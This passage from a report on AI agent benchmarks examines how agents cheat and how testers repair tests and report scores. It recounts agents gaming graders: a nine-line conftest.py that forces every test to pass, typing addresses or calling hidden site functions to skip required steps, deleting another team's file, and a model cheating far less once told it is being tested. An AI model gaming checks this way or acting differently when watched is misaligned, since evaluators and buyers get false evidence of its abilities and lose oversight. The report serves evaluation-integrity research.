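These differences are too large to be due to chance, except among the models at the top, where a few runs could change the order. Developers differ less if one compares only their newest models, since Gemini 4 Neon is much closer to the Claude models than to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates measure how often agents cheat. They don't show how much an instruction would change that or how much scores are inflated. Deleting another team's file is a serious failure, but it is quite different from copying the answer to a benchmark task.

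A low rate in one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the two Claude models on other planted shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although both have a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's test.

Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. In an environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line did not prohibit anything, but Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. For newer models, a warning that mentions monitoring, like Dreadnode's severe prompt, could therefore reduce cheating in the test without showing how the agent would behave in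 ordinary use.

peralice describes the work as tentative, since it took only a couple of days. As a comparison, peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with a known flaw in its grading, and raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. The model exploited the flaw by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the test measured.

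## Repairing the test and reporting the score

To remove a shortcut, a tester has to change the part of the test that makes it possible. Shao and colleagues suggest repairs for each of the five sources of exposure they identify. Most repairs have a drawback, often that they make the test less like real work.

| Source of exposure | Repair | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | Remove names, links and identifiers that lead to a public solution, or write new tasks | New tasks take time to write, and blocking the internet also removes documentation |
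| Hidden state | Keep answers and grading files on a machine the agent cannot reach | More work to set up, but little loss of realism |
| Generation mechanism | Draw hidden parameters from a private source and vary them | Scores from different draws are harder to compare |
| Interaction feedback | Limit the number of attempts and the detail of each response | Real work often provides detailed feedback |
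| Evaluation pipeline | Check that submissions are valid, reset the system between runs and attack the grader before release | Strict checks can reject unusual but correct work |

On WebArena, testers can fairly easily keep the agent away from the answers by running its browser on a machine without the answer files. The test stays just as realistic, because real shopping sites don't have answer files.

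Software repair benchmarks are harder to fix because their tests have to run the agent's code. SWE-bench Verified restores its own test files before grading but leaves any new files in place. Wang and colleagues show that an agent can add a nine-line file, `conftest.py`, that the testing program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. Moving the tests to a fresh container would not help, because the file is part of the submission. The tester would have to remove such files, which could break an honest repair that needs one.

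Test designers can set fairly precise limits on feedback. A pass-or-fail response reveals at most one bit of information, so 400 responses cannot reveal 1,000 independent yes-or-no labels. A score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values and reveals up to log₂ 101 bits, or about 6.7, so 400 scores could in principle reveal all the labels.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) varies the hidden parameters in its 41 families of electrical engineering problems by using a private seed to generate a new case for each family. All three agents tested did slightly better on the new cases than on the public ones. OpenAI's Codex, for example, averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones. This is good evidence that the agents had not simply memorised the public cases. However, a shortcut that worked on every case in a family would raise both scores.

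New tasks can contain an old shortcut if the tester builds them the same way as the old ones. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend another audit whenever the tasks, agents, scaffold or grader change.

### Repairing cloned websites

The most direct way to stop agents from using memorised addresses is to change the site's address patterns and reject the old ones. This makes the test somewhat harsher than the real web, where many sites redirect old addresses to new ones. Replacing addresses with random strings would be even less realistic, because people get useful information from readable addresses.

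*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests drift more broadly by changing the whole site. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on web designs from different periods. The data and the 231 goals stay the same, so any difference in an agent's score comes from the version or from chance. Ishmam and Marino found that agents working from page text became brittle after training on a single version. Training on successful runs from several versions raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4% to 37.7%.

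*TimeWarp* provides much of the drift test that Kapoor and colleagues asked for, but its six versions are public, so developers can prepare for all of them. A tester could keep a seventh version private. The changes that Ishmam and Marino describe are mainly to layout, page code and the way people use the site. Agents can still use `goto`, so a rule like SteP's could still work after all these changes if the addresses stayed the same.

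Testing agents on unseen sites would make site-specific rules useless, but someone has to build those sites and keep them private. Live websites are cheaper and more varied, but they change without warning. *WebRetriever* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, developed an agent on 100 of its public tasks and could not reach 16 of the sites. In 13 tasks, the stored answer was out of date or used a different definition from the site. Moving to live sites can therefore prevent some unearned passes but also cause agents to fail tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability.

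A third option is to ban agents from typing web addresses. Han's agent came second in a contest based on WebRetriever, whose rules require agents to work through each site's interface. An early version could open any address and did so 692 times in 70 practice tasks. It requested data directly from sites' servers in 18 tasks and visited search engines in 21. Such shortcuts produced 58% of its correct answers.

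Han then removed the agent's ability to open a web address instead of telling the model not to use it. The control code now rejects any attempt and returns the reason. In a final check on 24 tasks, the agent reached every destination page through the site's own interface. The 58% figure does not measure how much the shortcut inflated the score, because the agent might have found some of those answers by clicking.

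A ban also has to cover less obvious ways of controlling the browser. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes an agent that had trouble with a moving pop-up and unresponsive buttons while booking a hotel. The agent searched the site's code, found hidden functions for the task, and called one by entering a script command as a web address. It then wrote the checkout page's address manually. The task looked complete, but the agent had bypassed the controls it was supposed to use.

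The main objection to banning typed addresses is that people type them too. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* describes direct navigation as a way to recover when clicking fails, and says an agent that recognises a site's address pattern needs only a fraction of the usual tool calls. Scores under a ban would therefore understate how efficient such an agent is in practice. A ban can also make tasks impossible. Han lists six tasks that the agent failed for structural reasons, one reason being that the answer requires a typed address.

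Banning typed addresses makes sense if the score is meant to show that an agent can operate unfamiliar interfaces. If it is meant to show that an agent can get jobs done on the web, it is better to allow typed addresses and measure how much they add to the score. A tester could also allow only addresses that the agent has already seen in links. This would block SteP's rule but also penalise an agent that noticed a pattern during the run and used it sensibly.

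### Choosing held-out tasks

These repairs only deal with shortcuts that someone has thought of. Held-out tasks can expose others if they differ from the public tasks in the ways the agent is claimed to handle. New posts and users are enough to test an agent that will moderate one unchanged forum, but to support a claim about general web skill, developers must not have seen any of the held-out tasks, which should preferably be on new sites.

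Solving the new cases in the power benchmark shows that an agent can solve more problems from the same 41 families, but not that it can solve a new kind of engineering problem.

Only three of the 18 domain-general benchmarks in Kapoor and colleagues' May 2025 survey had suitable held-out tasks or plans to add them. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since.

More recent papers suggest that the problem persists. The designers of GAIA keep its test set private, but *VeRO* (2026) notes that researchers evaluate their agents on the public validation set instead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that 11 of the 13 agent scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had been tested on only one benchmark. The scores of those 11 scaffolds give little evidence of whether their performance carries over to other kinds of work.

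When new held-out tasks are too expensive, Kapoor and colleagues suggest trying the leading agents on the corresponding real task. For example, agents tested on an imitation shop could be tried on Amazon. They admit that this is not always practical. A buyer could run a similar check with a small trial on its own websites.

### What WebArena Verified fixes

*WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. The team clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected faulty graders and kept the original cloned sites. The new release fixes several of the faults that earlier audits found:

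- Graders compare the whole answer with the reference after standardising dates, currencies and similar details. An agent can no longer pass by listing many possible answers.
- No language model judges the answers, so an agent cannot pass by misleading the judge, and the judge cannot wrongly accept an empty reply.
- Agents must give a specific reason when they cannot do a task, such as a missing item or a lack of permission. Answering "N/A" to every odd request no longer works.
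- When a task changes something on a site, the grader checks the site's stored data.

The release also requires agents to state what kind of job they did. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide from the release's publisher, ServiceNow, describes an agent that must retrieve data but only opens the page containing it. The original grader could pass this agent because it checked only the page, but the new grader fails it.

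On the one baseline agent the team evaluated, the repairs reduced false negatives (correct work marked as a failure) by about 11%. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found many such errors when they checked runs that the original grading had failed on a 165-task subset. Correcting these errors raised GPT-5.5's score in one setup from 43 passes (26.1%) to 57 (34.5%). Across four setups, the increase was between 5.5 and 8.5 percentage points. But the reviewers corrected only failures, so any unearned passes stayed in the score.

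WebArena Verified does little to stop agents from typing a page's address instead of browsing to it. One task asks the agent to open its to-do page on GitLab, and the grader checks that the agent reached `/dashboard/todos` and reported the right kind of job, so an agent that typed the address would pass. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* adds that there may be no check on browsing in tasks that only retrieve information.

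The software does have an optional check that could help. When someone follows a link, the browser normally tells the site which page the link was on, in a field called the referer. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, a grader can require a particular referer, such as a shop's search page. This would usually fail an agent that typed a product's address. But an agent could still pass by typing the address of the search results and clicking once, and the check would wrongly fail an agent that found the product through a menu. The check is probably more useful for flagging runs for review than for deciding whether they pass.

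The release saves a record of the browser's network traffic, which makes this kind of review possible after the run. The record includes every address the browser requested, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of how it reached a page. A tester can also use the record to regrade old runs when a grader changes, without restarting the websites.

### Repeated attack and repair

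Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack, their automated auditor, to repair benchmarks. In each round, BenchJack tries to exploit the test, and a second coding agent patches the flaws BenchJack exploited. The process ends when BenchJack finds no working exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

A single round of patching was often not enough. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the agent's work and the grader share an environment, were still highly exploitable.

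Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks where repairs had worked well: WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each were still exploitable, and none were on WebArena or OSWorld. They describe this as a fall from near 100%, although the first exploit had worked on only about a third of AgentBench's tasks.

This is good evidence that repeated attacks find flaws that a single round misses. It does not show that the four tests are valid. A result of 0% means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a stronger attacker might find one. Claude Code powered both the attacker and the defender, so they may have missed the same flaws.

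BenchJack also looks for ways to score without doing the tasks at all, whereas SteP's address rule replaces only one part of a task. So WebArena could have no exploitable tasks by BenchJack's measure and still give credit for address shortcuts.

The exploit rate does not measure whether honest agents can still pass. A grader that rejected every submission would have an exploit rate of zero, so after each patch the tester should run known correct solutions as well as new attacks. Patching also does not change scores from older versions until someone reruns or regrades those agents.

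### What to publish with a score

Even when a test has been repaired well, its scores are hard to interpret if readers don't know how the agent earned them. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compares the scores that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models within about a week of each other. Anthropic and Google listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. Google copied its figure from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the score.

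The tables differed even more on AutomationBench:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The two figures for Opus 5 are 23.4 points apart, three times its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's table. Marie thinks the companies probably used different benchmark versions, scaffolds, tools, budgets or scoring methods, but they published too little about their setups to show which. The gap shows how little a reader can conclude from a percentage and the name of a benchmark, but it is not evidence that any agent took a shortcut.

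Other developers disclose some of the missing details. *Surfer 2* (2025) states that its agent received extra prompts for different categories of WebArena task. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks and explains that the other 23 needed Wikipedia data the team could not download. If an agent scored 60% on the 789 tasks, counting the other 23 as failures would lower its score to 58.3%. The version also matters, because the abstract of *WebArena Verified* describes a "hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's guide lists 258.

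Gan and colleagues report GPT-5.5's scores with and without written, site-specific directions, such as which menus to open and which fields to fill in. The directions did not include the answers. With up to 25 steps per task, GPT-5.5 passed 63 of the 165 tasks with the directions and 57 without them, after human correction. It passed 20 tasks only with the directions and 14 only without them, so the net gain of six could be due to chance. Publishing both scores lets buyers choose the one that matches how they plan to use the agent.

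Shao and colleagues want developers to publish what the agent could and could not access, how much of the evidence they audited and, where possible, the score inflation. The example report below, for a web agent, uses invented numbers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Ability claimed | Routine jobs on websites the agent has not been prepared for |
| Test | Version 2.1, with 400 tasks on eight cloned sites and none excluded |
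| Agent | Exact model and scaffold versions, one attempt per task, up to 50 steps |
| Allowed resources | Clicking, typing, scrolling and opening any address on the eight sites |
| Withheld resources | Other websites, stored answers and the grader |
| Site-specific content in the scaffold | Address patterns for three sites, written after the developers read the public tasks |
| Transcripts audited | A model read all 400, and people checked the 70 it flagged and 60 of the others |
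| Audit result | 58 passes used a supplied address pattern, with no cheating found |
| Score with the patterns | 248 of 400 (62.0%) |
| Score without the patterns | 212 of 400 (53.0%) |
| Score inflation | 9.0 points |
| Score with the patterns after the sites' addresses changed | 188 of 400 (47.0%) |
| Score on held-out tasks | 98 of 200 on four unseen sites (49.0%) |
| Score of an agent that does nothing | 4 of 400 (1.0%) |

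The developer should also say how uncertain the inflation is. Suppose *u* tasks passed only with the patterns, *v* passed only without them, and there were *n* tasks in total. The inflation is (*u* − *v*)/*n*, and an approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n*) / *n*

If *u* is 44 and *v* is 8, the inflation is 9.0 points, plus or minus 3.4. The agent used a supplied pattern in 58 passes, but it failed at most 44 of those tasks without the pattern, so it must have completed at least 14 of them another way.

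The audit also has a margin of error. If people check a random 60 of the 330 unflagged transcripts and find no problems, up to about 5% of the 330, or around 16 runs, could still contain one.

The headline score of 62.0% is the wrong measure of the ability this developer claims, because the agent was prepared for three of the sites. The 53.0% without the patterns and the 49.0% on unseen sites are better estimates. A company that wants the agent only for those three sites should ask for its scores on them with the patterns included. It should also ask who will update the patterns, since the score fell to 47.0% when the addresses changed. To confirm that outdated patterns caused this fall, the developer would also have to run the agent on the changed sites without the patterns.

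The four agent scores in this example require 1,400 runs, compared with 400 for the headline score alone. Han paid $170 to $230 per 100 tasks, so all 1,400 runs would cost roughly $2,400 to $3,200. A developer with less money could repeat only the tasks on the three sites with supplied patterns, because removing the patterns should make little difference elsewhere.
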